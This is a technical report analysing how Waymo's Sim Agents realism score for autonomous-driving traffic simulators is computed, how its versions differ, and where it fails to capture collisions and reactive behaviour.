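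Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to recordings that leave out the reasons for a driver's actions, such as an obstacle that the recording car's sensors couldn't see. A loss of variety probably also contributed, because a simulator whose rollouts are all alike gets a low likelihood whenever the real driver did something different. With the filter, the average displacement error fell from 3.88 to 3.55 metres, but the error of the closest rollout rose from 1.99 to 3.34. The closest of the 32 rollouts was hardly better than a typical one, which suggests that they had become much alike.

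### How Waymo computes the realism score

In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a simulator starts from 11 recorded positions per road user and produces 32 rollouts, each 80 steps (eight seconds) long. It must move every car, cyclist and pedestrian present at the end of that recorded history, up to 128. The challenge leaves out road users who appear later to keep the task manageable. Montali and colleagues used 44,520 scenes for the test.

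Waymo's evaluation reduces each trajectory to a few features and scores each feature separately. Ideally, the score would be the probability that the simulator assigns to the entire recorded continuation. In a full scene, that continuation consists of three coordinates and a heading for 128 road users at 80 steps, or 40,960 numbers, and 32 samples are too few to estimate a probability distribution over so many numbers. Waymo can't calculate the probability from the simulator itself either, because entrants upload only the finished trajectories.

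The original version had nine measures. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. Three describe interaction: the distance to the nearest object, whether the road user collided with anything during the rollout, and the time to collision with any vehicle it is following. The other two are the distance to the nearest road edge and whether the road user ever left the road.

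For each road user and each feature, the evaluator pools the 2,560 values from 32 rollouts of 80 steps each into one histogram. Ahmadi and colleagues describe histograms with 20 bins. The evaluator adds 0.1 to the count in every bin so that none has zero probability, then looks up the probability of the bin that contains each recorded value. For collisions and road departures, each rollout instead supplies a single yes or no.

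Let $\hat{P}_{d,a}(k)$ be the histogram's probability for bin $k$, for feature $d$ and road user $a$, and let $k^*_{d,a,t}$ be the bin that contains the recorded value at step $t$. In Ahmadi and colleagues' notation, the score for one scene is

$$\text{realism} \;=\; \sum_{d} w_d\, m_d, \qquad m_d \;=\; \left[\,\prod_{(a,t)\in V} \hat{P}_{d,a}\!\left(k^*_{d,a,t}\right)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

Here $V$ is the set of road users and time steps with usable recorded data, and $w_d$ is the weight of feature $d$. The term $m_d$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which equals the exponential of their average logarithm. The final score is the average over all scenes. According to Wang and colleagues, the simulator has to move every road user, but the evaluator scores only selected ones, mostly those with a long enough recorded future.

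An invented example shows the calculation for one car's speed, with 4 rollouts of 5 steps each and 4 bins. The recorded speeds were 6, 8, 9, 11 and 12 metres per second.

| Speed (m/s) | Simulated values | After adding 0.1 | Probability | Recorded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.103 | 0 |
| 5–10 | 10 | 10.1 | 0.495 | 3 |
| 10–15 | 8 | 8.1 | 0.397 | 2 |
| 15–20 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 |

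The probabilities come from dividing by 20.4, the new total. The score for speed is

$$m_{\text{speed}} \;=\; \left(0.495^3 \times 0.397^2\right)^{1/5} \;\approx\; 0.453$$

If the last recorded speed had been 16 metres per second, which none of the rollouts reached, the score would have dropped to 0.188, or to zero without the added 0.1.

### Why a copy of the log scores below 1

If the simulator in this example had copied the recorded speeds exactly in all four rollouts, the histogram would contain 12 values between 5 and 10 metres per second and 8 between 10 and 15. After smoothing, the probabilities would be 0.593 and 0.397, and the score would be only 0.505.

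Even a perfect copy of the log gives each recorded speed a probability well below 1, because the histogram pools all the time steps and records how often the car drove at each speed but not when. Montali and colleagues chose this deliberately. With a separate histogram for each step, a copied log would score close to 1, but a simulated car that braked realistically half a second later than the real one would score badly.

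The best possible score depends on how much the recorded values vary. Ignoring the smoothing, if a share $p_k$ of the recorded values falls in bin $k$, the score is $\prod_k q_k^{\,p_k}$. This is largest when the simulated shares $q_k$ equal the recorded ones, and its value is then

$$\prod_k p_k^{\,p_k} \;=\; \exp\Big(\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

A car that stays in one speed bin for eight seconds can score at most 1, while a car that divides its time equally between four bins can score at most 0.25. This limit doesn't apply to collisions, because each rollout produces only one collision result.

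### Results of the 2023 challenge

Montali and colleagues received 24 test submissions from ten teams in 2023 and compared them with deliberately crude simulators. One, the random agent, scattered every road user around the same spot near the vehicle under test. Another, the constant-velocity agent, kept everyone moving at their last recorded speed and heading. The best entry, MVTE, was a neural network that generated each rollout with one of three trained versions to add variety.

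| Feature | Weight | Random | Constant velocity | MVTE | Copied log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.445 | 0.561 |
| Acceleration | 0.09 | 0.044 | 0.058 | 0.222 | 0.330 |
| Turning speed | 0.09 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.535 | 0.563 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.09 | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.481 | 0.489 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.09 | 0.000 | 0.208 | 0.383 | 0.485 |
| Collision | 0.18 | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
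| Time to collision | 0.09 | 0.734 | 0.737 | 0.832 | 0.881 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.09 | 0.178 | 0.454 | 0.664 | 0.713 |
| Road departure | 0.18 | 0.287 | 0.455 | 0.908 | 1.000 |
| **Realism score** | | **0.155** | **0.287** | **0.645** | **0.722** |

Montali and colleagues state that collisions and road departures count double. The weights in the table reproduce their published totals and add up to 0.99, so a perfect result on every feature would have scored 0.99. Their published formula also divides by the number of features, but the totals match only without that division.

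The useful part of the scale is much narrower than 0 to 1. MVTE closed about 82% of the gap between the scores of constant velocity and the copied log. It nearly reached the limit on turning acceleration but fell well short on linear acceleration and distance to the nearest object. Time-to-collision scores barely differ between good simulators and useless ones, presumably because most road users aren't closely following anyone. Time to collision accounts for more than 40% of the random agent's total score.

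The ranking by average displacement error was different. One of Montali and colleagues' own baselines, a motion-prediction model called Wayformer, produced 32 copies of its most likely rollout. Its average error was 2.50 metres, compared with 3.86 for MVTE, but its realism score was only 0.575. Drawing 32 different rollouts from the same model raised the score by 11%.

The single-future Wayformer scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second. When it replanned ten times a second, as a strictly reactive simulator would, its score fell to 0.338. Its developers had trained it only on recorded situations, and frequent replanning made it continue more often from its own slightly wrong positions. Entrants with models of this kind could therefore raise their scores by making their simulated drivers slower to react.

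### Changes to the score since 2023

Waymo has revised the calculation several times. On 5 December 2023, it corrected how it detected collisions and road departures, which raised most scores. The 2023 figures above include this correction, and the earlier results are on Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* page.

In March 2024, Waymo made its estimates of speed and acceleration smoother and chose new histogram bins. For detecting collisions, it replaced rectangular outlines with capsules, whose rounded ends fit real vehicles better. It also fixed errors in detecting road departures near overpasses. The 2024 rules explicitly allowed simulators to replan as rarely as once a second and fill in the steps between, whereas the 2023 rules had required replanning ten times a second.

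The weights also changed. In the 2023 version, the motion features had a combined weight of 0.36, interaction 0.36 and the map 0.27. The 2024 results in *UniMM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with weights of 0.20 for motion, 0.45 for interaction and 0.35 for the map. This change would therefore have raised the score of a simulator with jerky but collision-free traffic.

The 2025 version, which Waymo still uses for its leaderboard, adds a tenth feature, whether a vehicle ran a red light. It also counts time to collision only for vehicles, leaving out pedestrians and cyclists.

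Lin and colleagues list three models with scores from both of the earlier versions:

| Model | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.6587 | 0.7591 |
| MVTE | 0.6448 | 0.7302 |
| GUMP | 0.6432 | 0.7431 |

MVTE's 2024 score is higher than the 0.722 that a copy of the log received in 2023, so anyone who compared scores across the two versions would conclude that MVTE was more realistic than the recorded traffic. No fixed correction converts scores from one version to the other, because the models' scores rose by different amounts. MVTE and GUMP even switched order in the ranking, although their developers may have changed the models between submissions. A fair comparison requires scoring both models' rollouts with the same version of the evaluation code.

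Published tables sometimes mix scores from different versions. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports 0.7145 on the 2025 version for a simulator that lets users adjust each driver's speed or caution. Its comparison table also includes another simulator, TrafficBots, with its score from the 2024 version.

### Current scores and the rule-based simulator SUMO

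The best 2025-version results reported in 2026 are just under 0.79. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for a simulator trained only to imitate recorded traffic, and lists 0.7857 for Ahmadi and colleagues' simulator, which they trained directly to raise the realism score. Lu and colleagues list constant velocity at the bottom of the range, at 0.3985, but their table mixes versions, so this may not be a 2025-version figure.

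The gap of 0.0008 at the top is tiny, but it may not be due to chance. Lin and colleagues scored four models on two separate sets of about 44,000 scenes each, and no model's score differed by more than 0.0003 between the sets. This doesn't establish whether such a gap matters to anyone testing a planner. Cornelisse discusses several limitations of the score in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*.

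Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, measured how closely traffic driven by hand-written rules matches recorded traffic. SUMO is an open-source simulator that transport engineers use to study traffic flow. Its cars follow fixed rules for keeping distance, changing lanes and crossing junctions. Liang converted Waymo's maps into SUMO's format and randomly drew settings such as reaction time and braking strength for each driver, so that the 32 rollouts would differ.

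SUMO, which has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, scored 0.6532 on the 2024 version, against 0.7511 for a version of SMART with 8 million. Liang calculates that SUMO reaches 86.9% of the best learned simulator's realism, but this percentage overstates how close SUMO comes, because even useless simulators score well above zero. By the same calculation, constant velocity reached 44% of the winning score in 2023.

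SUMO was weakest on motion, where it scored 0.329 against SMART's 0.445. Even its closest rollout was 5.83 metres from the log on average, compared with 1.54 for SMART. Some of this error probably comes from the conversion rather than from SUMO's driving rules. The data don't include drivers' destinations, so Liang guessed a route for each car. SUMO also can't represent driveways or car parks, so Liang kept some vehicles there stationary and moved others at a constant speed.

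Self-play simulators score between SUMO and the models trained on logs. On a nine-feature version of the score, Cornelisse and colleagues measured 0.68 for drivers trained purely by self-play and 0.725 when training was also constrained by a small amount of human driving data. A small version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755. Pure self-play did worst on the motion features, with a group score of 0.22, as one might expect from training without examples of human acceleration.

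An eight-second test may be too short to show how much a learned simulator can get worse as its errors build up. Liang also ran three simulators for 60 seconds. SUMO had a road-departure rate of 0.7%, compared with 2.1% for SMART and 15.3% for TrafficBots. Its collision rate was 0.5%, compared with 0.4% for SMART and 25.1% for TrafficBots. These figures suggest that SUMO stays stable for longer than TrafficBots and keeps to the road better than SMART. They aren't evidence that SUMO's traffic is realistic over a minute, since simulated cars that never moved would have collided even less often.

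## What a realism score does and does not show

The scores of the leading simulators on Waymo's challenge now differ by less than a thousandth of a point. An evaluator can find out what a difference in score means by scoring traffic whose quality is already known. The evaluator needs traffic that matches the log as well as possible to set a ceiling, useless traffic to set a floor, and good traffic with one known fault added.

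Cornelisse audited the Waymo score this way, starting with scenes that contained no recorded collisions or road departures. On these scenes, 32 copies of the log scored 0.820 and a random policy scored 0.454. The usable range was therefore 0.366 wide, and a raw score of 0.6, which sounds respectable, was less than halfway up it. Cornelisse suggests dividing every score by the ceiling for the same scenes. Subtracting the floor as well makes the numbers easier to read:

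$$\text{rescaled score} \;=\; \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Emerge Lab, which publishes PufferDrive, the open-source simulator used in the audit, lists realism scores of 0.833 for a copied log, 0.795 for a version of SMART, 0.737 for a self-play driver and 0.497 for a random driver. On a scale where the random driver gets 0 and the copied log gets 1, SMART gets 0.89 and the self-play driver 0.71, which widens the gap between them from 0.058 to 0.17. Most of the gap comes from motion, where SMART scores 0.504 and the self-play driver 0.323. Their scores on the map features are almost equal, at 0.932 and 0.930.

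The floor for realism scores depends on which agent is treated as useless. The random agent in the 2023 challenge scored only 0.155. The audit's figures also come from PufferDrive's re-implementation of Waymo's code. In January, Cornelisse (2026) fixed bugs that had made PufferDrive's scores differ from Waymo's and replaced its random policy. It is unclear whether the audit predates this update, so the third decimal place of the audit's figures should not be relied on heavily.

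The ceiling is a bigger problem than the floor because it is the score of log replay, in which agents repeat their recorded behavior without reacting to the system being tested. A developer who wants reactive traffic therefore can't use a simulator's distance from the ceiling to judge how far it is from being a good simulator.

### Adding collisions to a copy of the log

To damage the copied log deliberately, Cornelisse marked collisions in it without changing anyone's movements. Marking one collision in each of the 32 rollouts cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Marking collisions at successive time steps in a single rollout barely changed the score after the first collision.

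Both results follow from counting collisions as yes or no and from the collision feature's weight, which is 0.25 in the version Cornelisse audited. With the smoothing described earlier, the scores should be roughly as follows.

| Rollouts with a collision | Collisions in each | Estimated probability of no collision | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.966 | 0.81 |
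| 1 | 80 | 0.966 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.57 |

In the last row, the score drops by almost the entire weight of the collision feature, so a worse result on that feature could not lower it much further. Collisions and road departures together make up half of the total weight.

Counting each rollout once is defensible, since a car that has crashed will often stay in contact with whatever it hit. But the realism score's yes-or-no count also treats a light tap and a severe crash as the same event. Cornelisse and colleagues measured the change in speed at impact for two self-play drivers. Of the collisions that the plain self-play driver caused, 23.3% changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, roughly the level above which serious injuries become much more likely. The figure was 2.0% for the driver trained with some human data.

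Changing when people act would be another kind of damage, and one more relevant to reactive traffic. The histograms don't record the order of events. If a following driver brakes one second before the car ahead does, instead of one second after, the histograms of that driver's speed and acceleration can stay the same, and the distance to the nearest object will change only a little. But a driver who brakes first is responding to something that hasn't happened yet, and no test of a planner should rely on such a driver.

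### Label errors and real mistakes

Cornelisse also checked 5,000 randomly chosen scenes from Waymo's training data and found that 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% went off the road. Nearly all of these must be labelling errors, like the recorded collisions described earlier. Some of the road departures may be real, such as cars pulling into driveways missing from the map.

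A simulator can lose points for not reproducing these errors. Cornelisse scored a policy that followed the log exactly but had all its collisions and road departures deleted. It scored 0.72, well below the score of an unaltered copy of the log on the same scenes. Cornelisse notes that 0.72 would rank 35th of 36 on the leaderboard, though this comparison is loose because the leaderboard uses different scenes and Waymo's own code.

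The loss looks too large for errors in 4.2% and 16.3% of trajectories. It is probably this large because the evaluator takes a geometric mean over the road users in a scene, and one very low value can sharply reduce that mean. Suppose a scene has five scored road users and the log wrongly shows one of them colliding. A simulator in which nobody collides matches the log for the other four, but its collision score for the scene drops to about 0.31.

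Montali and colleagues would answer that the benchmark is meant to match the distribution of real traffic, which includes mistakes. Some drivers are distracted, and a poor planner should sometimes collide with them in simulation. Several entrants in 2023 searched for collision-free futures, which Montali and colleagues describe as "trimming the tail of the distribution". One entry, CAD, discarded futures that contained a collision and drew new ones. This procedure would have removed even collisions that the vehicle under test caused, for example by pulling out in front of someone.

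Cornelisse concedes in a footnote that Waymo's researchers never presented the benchmark as a rating of driving policies. The audit is mainly about whether a policy drives like a person, while the challenge is about background traffic. For background traffic, the reply is right in principle, because traffic without human mistakes would make the test too easy. But it doesn't justify the 0.72 result, because a simulator that reproduces a faulty outline isn't reproducing the behavior of distracted drivers. Cleaning the data would fix that problem but leave hardly any crashes to compare with. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contains few examples of rare driving behavior, and suggest collecting more examples of close calls and collisions.

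### A higher realism score with more collisions

In a 2026 self-play study, Cornelisse and colleagues compared realism scores with collision rates on 10,000 held-out scenes. They measured collisions in two settings. In the first, the model drove one car among replayed traffic, and they counted only collisions in which the other vehicle was in front and the model's car was moving towards it. In the second, the model controlled every agent.

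| Driver | Realism score | At-fault collisions among replayed traffic | Collisions when it drives everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, 52 days of human data | 0.755 | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.725 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Self-play without human data | 0.680 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

SMART had the highest realism score, but it collided more than twice as often as the second driver in the first setting and about thirty times as often in the other. The driver with the lowest realism score had the most at-fault collisions, so collisions don't simply rise with realism. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, SMART's at-fault collision rate was 2.7%, within the 2.1 to 2.8% range of the better self-play drivers.

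A higher collision rate is worse for a planner, but background traffic should collide as often as human drivers do, so its rate can also be too low. People hardly ever crash in nine seconds of driving, so a rate of 6.1% among simulated cars is far too high. Even as a measure of how closely traffic matches human behaviour, the score ranked the first two drivers in the wrong order on collisions.

The collision rate had so little influence because a simulator in which a share $c$ of road users collide loses only about $0.25c$ from its score if nobody collides in the log. SMART's 6.1% collision rate lowers its score by only about 0.015, which its more human-like acceleration and speed can easily offset. If real drivers crashed in one clip out of a million and simulated drivers crashed in one out of a thousand, the simulated crash rate would be a thousand times too high, but the score would fall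 by only 0.00025. Scores for the same simulator differed by up to 0.0003 between the two sets of scenes that Lin and colleagues compared, so this error would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) also found that realism and success are separate goals. The researchers took a driving policy trained on recordings from Boston and adapted it to Singapore by self-play on Singapore's maps. At first, the success rate (the share of trips that reached their destination) rose from 42% to over 90%, and realism rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. But among the best versions of the policy, those with higher success rates had lower realism, and the researchers leave the choice between them to whoever deploys the policy.

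### Why averaging rewards leaving out rare events

The formula has another consequence because the evaluator combines results through logarithms within a scene but takes an ordinary average of probabilities across scenes. This report derives that consequence from the published definitions rather than taking it from a study of the challenge.

Consider a kind of situation in which 4% of cases truly end in a collision, and nothing in the opening second shows which ones. To keep the calculation simple, let the evaluator score one road user per scene and ignore the smoothing. A simulator that produces a collision in a share $c$ of its rollouts gives the recorded outcome a probability of $c$ in 4% of scenes and $1-c$ in the other 96%. Its average collision score is

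$$S(c) \;=\; 0.04\,c + 0.96\,(1-c) \;=\; 0.96 - 0.92\,c$$

A simulator with the correct collision rate, $c = 0.04$, scores 0.9232, while one that never produces a collision scores 0.96. With 32 rollouts and Waymo's smoothing, the scores are about 0.921 and 0.957. For any yes-or-no event that occurs in fewer than half of cases, a simulator that never produces the event scores higher than one that produces it at the correct rate.

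*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard test for this. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. An average of the probabilities' logarithms passes this test, but an average of the probabilities themselves does not. In the example, again with 32 rollouts and smoothing, the honest simulator's average logarithm is about −0.19 and the collision-free simulator's is about −0.23, so the honest one scores higher. Montali and colleagues begin with an average of logarithms over scenes as the ideal measure, but their final score is not proper because it converts each scene's result back into a probability before averaging.

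The effect is weaker when a scene contains several scored road users, because the evaluator combines them through logarithms. If there are $n$ of them and each independently has a true collision probability $p$, the rate $c$ that earns the most satisfies

$$\frac{c}{1-c} \;=\; \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

With $p = 0.04$, the best rate is 0.17% for two road users and 1.8% for five, and it approaches the true 4% only as the number of road users grows. But collisions aren't independent, because a crash between two cars involves both of them. If all the scored road users collide or none do, the best rate is zero again.

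Varied rollouts still score higher than identical ones, because features such as speed have many bins and identical rollouts usually miss some of them. Favoring the most common outcome raises the score most for yes-or-no events such as collisions, road departures and red-light violations. Developers may therefore gain points by removing rare events such as crashes, even when those crashes were realistic.

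Averaging logarithms over scenes would restore the right incentive, but it couldn't verify a rare crash rate. If one simulator produces a crash once in ten thousand rollouts and another once in a million, both will usually show no crashes in 32 rollouts. The smoothing then gives both the same estimated crash probability, about 0.3%.

### How small errors add up over a rollout

Even if a better measure showed that simulated people behave almost exactly like real ones at every step, that would guarantee little about a whole rollout.

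The usual measure for such a guarantee is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose that, after any history, the distribution of the simulated road users' next movements differs from that of real people's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. The planner follows the same rule in simulation and on the road, so it adds no error.

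Now imagine running the real and simulated worlds side by side from the same start. It is possible to pair their random choices so that both make the same next move with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. If they do, they again share the same history, and the argument repeats for the next step. After $T$ steps, the chance that they have never parted is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. Any outcome $E$, such as a crash, can differ between the two worlds only if they have parted, so

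$$\left|\,P_{\text{real}}(E) - P_{\text{sim}}(E)\,\right| \;\le\; 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove an equivalent result by tracking how much the two distributions overlap. Their error measure is twice the total variation, so their formula uses half of that measure. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler, looser bound of $\varepsilon$ times the number of steps, capped at 1.

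| Error per step | After 1 second (10 steps) | After 8 seconds (80 steps) | After 60 seconds (600 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.55 | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.45 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00008 | 0.0006 |

If the error per step is 0.01 for all the background agents together, the bound after eight seconds is 0.55 (the simpler formula gives 0.8). In a scene with 20 background agents that move independently at each step, an error of about 0.0005 per agent is enough to produce that combined error. If the true chance of a crash is one in 100,000, the simulator's crash rate could be anywhere from zero to about 55% without violating the bound. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would require an error of about one in eight million per step.

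The bound can't be tightened, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In a traffic version of that case, real drivers in some situation always stay attentive, while each simulated driver has a 1% chance at each step of becoming permanently inattentive. After 80 steps, 55% of the simulated drivers would be inattentive and none of the real ones would be.

Most errors are less harmful than this. They may cancel out, or affect a parked car that nobody comes near. Total variation is also a harsh measure for positions, since a simulator that always places a car one centimetre from its true position has the maximum error of 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an alternative that uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the positions are. For a fixed sequence of actions, the total error then depends on whether small differences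 grow or shrink from step to step. If they do neither, an error of one centimetre per step adds up to at most about 80 centimetres in eight seconds. This bound is much more informative, but 80 centimetres can still separate a near miss from a crash.

The bounds also all require the error to stay small after every history that the tested planner can create, but logs contain only the histories that earlier driving created. Suppose simulated drivers match real people perfectly in every logged situation but never brake when a car merges 1.5 seconds ahead of them. If the log contains no such merge, no comparison with the log can reveal the fault, but a new planner that merges into gaps that short will trigger it every time.

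*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also gives a version of the bound for errors measured only on logged data. This version adds a term for how much the tested policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data. In the earlier merging example, the old planner accepted short gaps 1% of the time and the new one 80%. Over a horizon of about 80 steps, the extra term alone is roughly 400 times the largest possible difference, so the bound is uninformative. If the old planner had never accepted short gaps, the term would be infinite.

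As a partial remedy, Montali and colleagues suggest running each submitted simulator with planners that its developers don't control. This would put the simulated drivers in situations the developers didn't choose, but the evaluator would still need evidence of how real people behave in those situations.

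## Testing how simulated drivers respond to a vehicle that departs from the record

Waymo's challenge requires one model for the vehicle under test and another for everyone else, but the same developer supplies both, and they can be copies of one network. If a network that drives every vehicle predicts that the tested car will continue through a junction, the prediction comes true because the network also drives that car. Zhang and colleagues note that this lets a simulator coordinate vehicles and avoid collisions that would otherwise happen. The network loses this advantage when an outside planner takes over one of the vehicles, but the realism score can't measure this loss because Waymo never puts an outside planner into the scene.

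*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in a Waymo scene simulated with TrafficBots V1.5, a learned traffic model. When the model controlled every agent, the tested car went through a junction without slowing down, although in the recording it had stopped for a yellow light. When the tested car was made to follow its recorded path, the simulated driver behind didn't react and ran into it.

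A second problem is that the model can learn misleading correlations from logs. Suppose a recorded car braked hard for a child who does not appear in the log, and the driver behind had also seen the child. A model trained on many such recordings learns that drivers behind a hard-braking car tend to be alert. If a new planner then brakes for a shadow, the real driver behind has no warning and reacts later, but the simulated one is still alert. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) explains that this error confuses conditioning on an action, which treats it as evidence about its causes, with intervening, which does not. The two give the same prediction if the model can observe everything that influenced the action. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) applies this distinction to driving and warns that feeding a planned action into a predictive model does not by itself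 identify how the world would respond.

### Putting the tested car back on its recorded path

Schofield and colleagues run each scene twice, with 32 rollouts each time. In the first run the simulator drives everyone, and in the second the vehicle under test follows its recorded path while the simulator drives the rest. Let $R_i$ be the realism score of scene $i$ in the first run and $\hat{R}_i$ its score in the second. The drop in the score is

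$$\Delta_i \;=\; R_i - \hat{R}_i$$

The forced car matches the recording perfectly, which raises $\hat{R}_i$ and can hide worse behaviour by the others. The researchers therefore calculate another drop, $\Delta_i^{\text{bg}}$, from the same rollouts but without scoring the vehicle under test. This background-only version misses collisions with that vehicle, so they count a scene as a failure of the simulator if either drop exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

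$$\text{simulator failure rate} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\big\{\, i : \Delta_i > \tau \;\text{ or }\; \Delta_i^{\text{bg}} > \tau \,\big\}\Big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of scenes. Suppose a scene scores 0.70 when the simulator drives every car and 0.62 with the forced car. The drop of 0.08 exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the scene counts as a failure. If the background-only score falls only from 0.68 to 0.67, the problem is probably in how the forced car and a neighbour interact.

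The researchers tested TrafficBots V1.5 on 4,393 scenes, a tenth of Waymo's validation set. They chose 0.05 because it was the gap between TrafficBots and the leading model on Waymo's leaderboard at the time. The failure rate was 16.7% when they scored only the road users that Waymo normally scores. But Waymo's selection leaves out some of the road users that influence the tested vehicle. When the researchers used an existing dataset to identify these "causal" agents and added them, the rate rose to 24.8%, or about 1,090 scenes.

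The forced car also changed the background-only score more for the causal agents, by an average of 0.042, compared with 0.025 for the agents that Waymo normally scores. The simulator was therefore less reliable for the causal agents, which are the road users that matter most in a test of the planner.

Schofield and colleagues propose a remedy called control dropout. During training, each road user has a 10% chance of following its recorded path instead of the model's path, so the model is trained alongside vehicles it doesn't control. The table gives results for the road users that Waymo normally scores. A scene counts as improved if its background-only score rose by more than 0.05 when the tested car followed the log.

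| Model | Realism score | Simulator failures | Improved scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% | 6.4% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

GUMP had a higher realism score than TrafficBots but failed more than twice as often. Control dropout more than halved TrafficBots' failures but slightly lowered its realism score, so a developer who looked only at the realism score would have no reason to use control dropout.

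Random differences between two sets of rollouts probably explain little of why some scenes improved and others got worse. After control dropout, only 0.3% of scenes improved by more than the threshold, which suggests that chance rarely moves a score that far. The average changes are less trustworthy than the counts, because Schofield and colleagues define the average as a mean of absolute values, which can't be negative, yet they list −0.003 for SMART.

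They attribute SMART's result to its training, in which every prediction starts from a recorded history, so the model never adapts to controlling every agent. But the forced car also follows its recorded path, so this test gives SMART the kind of history it was trained on. Log replay would do even better, with a failure rate of zero, because its background agents move the same way in both runs.

Simulated drivers that respond to the tested car should match the log slightly better when that car follows its recorded path, because the recorded drivers were reacting to that path. A change of zero in the score is therefore not quite the right target. SMART's background-only score barely changed, which could mean that its simulated drivers handle an outside driver well or that they respond little to one. Distinguishing the two requires a tested car that does something not in the log.

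### 2,636 departures from the log

ReactSim-Bench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, supplies test vehicles that depart from the record. It uses scenes from the nuPlan dataset, each with one second of history and eight seconds to simulate. The researchers first looked for scenes in which other vehicles were close enough to interact with the vehicle under test. To produce varied manoeuvres, they removed a learned planner's navigation instructions and increased the randomness of its output, then ran it 16 times in each scene.

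Rules then removed paths that stayed too close to the log, left the road, broke physical limits, involved too little interaction, or ran into stationary or slow vehicles. People checked the rest by hand and kept at most one per scene, and only if the other drivers could avoid the conflict by driving reasonably.

Of the 2,636 departures, 937 are longitudinal, in which the car follows roughly its recorded route but speeds up, slows down or stops. In another 900, the car changes lane, merges somewhere else or otherwise shifts sideways. The other 799 are directional, such as a left turn where the recorded car went straight.

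When Zhang and colleagues replayed the recorded traffic around these paths, 83.46% of scenes contained a collision with the vehicle under test. The researchers chose scenes and paths that would cause conflict, so this figure is a poor guide to how often replay fails in ordinary testing, but it shows that traffic has to react to pass the test.

The main measure is the number of background vehicles per scene that are at fault in a collision with the tested car. A background vehicle is at fault if, for example, its front bumper hits the tested car, but not if it had stopped or the tested car was behind it. A second measure is the number of background vehicles that come within half a second of hitting a tested car ahead of them. The benchmark also records collisions among background vehicles, driving off the road or against traffic, and physically implausible acceleration or steering.

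The models in the table plan twice a second. MTR is a motion-prediction network, while CTG and VBD are diffusion models, which turn random noise into paths step by step. CATK is SMART trained further in closed loop, and TrajTok uses a different vocabulary of movements. The last two columns come from a conventional realism test, in which the model also drives the vehicle under test.

| Traffic | At-fault collisions per 100 scenes | Close approaches per 100 scenes | Implausible accelerations | Collisions per 100 scenes, model drives everyone | Average distance from log |
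|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 98.3 | 153.8 | 0.16% | – | – |
| MTR | 14.6 | 58.2 | 0.64% | 7.8 | 2.55 m |
| CTG | 62.0 | 94.8 | 10.87% | 25.3 | 1.94 m |
| VBD | 22.8 | 47.1 | 0.01% | 8.2 | 1.16 m |
| SMART | 14.2 | 39.8 | 9.74% | 1.3 | 0.80 m |
| CATK | 14.3 | 40.3 | 10.25% | 1.0 | 0.80 m |
| TrajTok | 14.1 | 41.7 | 3.23% | 1.0 | 0.83 m |

SMART had about 86% fewer collisions than replay, so it can't have stayed steady in Schofield and colleagues' test just by ignoring the tested car. It still collided about eleven times as often as when it controlled every agent itself. Some of that increase comes from the harder scenes, since a car that cuts in is more dangerous than one that follows its recorded path, whatever controls the other cars.

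Zhang and colleagues conclude that more realistic models do not necessarily respond better, and give two examples. In the first, CATK beat SMART on realism but had slightly more collisions in the response test. The published averages amount to 376 collisions for CATK and 374 for SMART over 2,636 scenes, so this difference is meaningless. In the second, CTG stayed closer to the log than MTR and matched recorded motion better, but collided four times as often in the response test. However, CTG also had three times as many collisions as MTR when each model controlled every agent, so a realism measure that included collisions might have ranked them correctly.

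VBD stayed much closer to the log than MTR and matched recorded motion better, and the two had similar collision rates when they controlled every vehicle. But when the scene included a car they did not control, VBD had 600 at-fault collisions and MTR had 384. The measures of response also disagree, because VBD had fewer close approaches than MTR.

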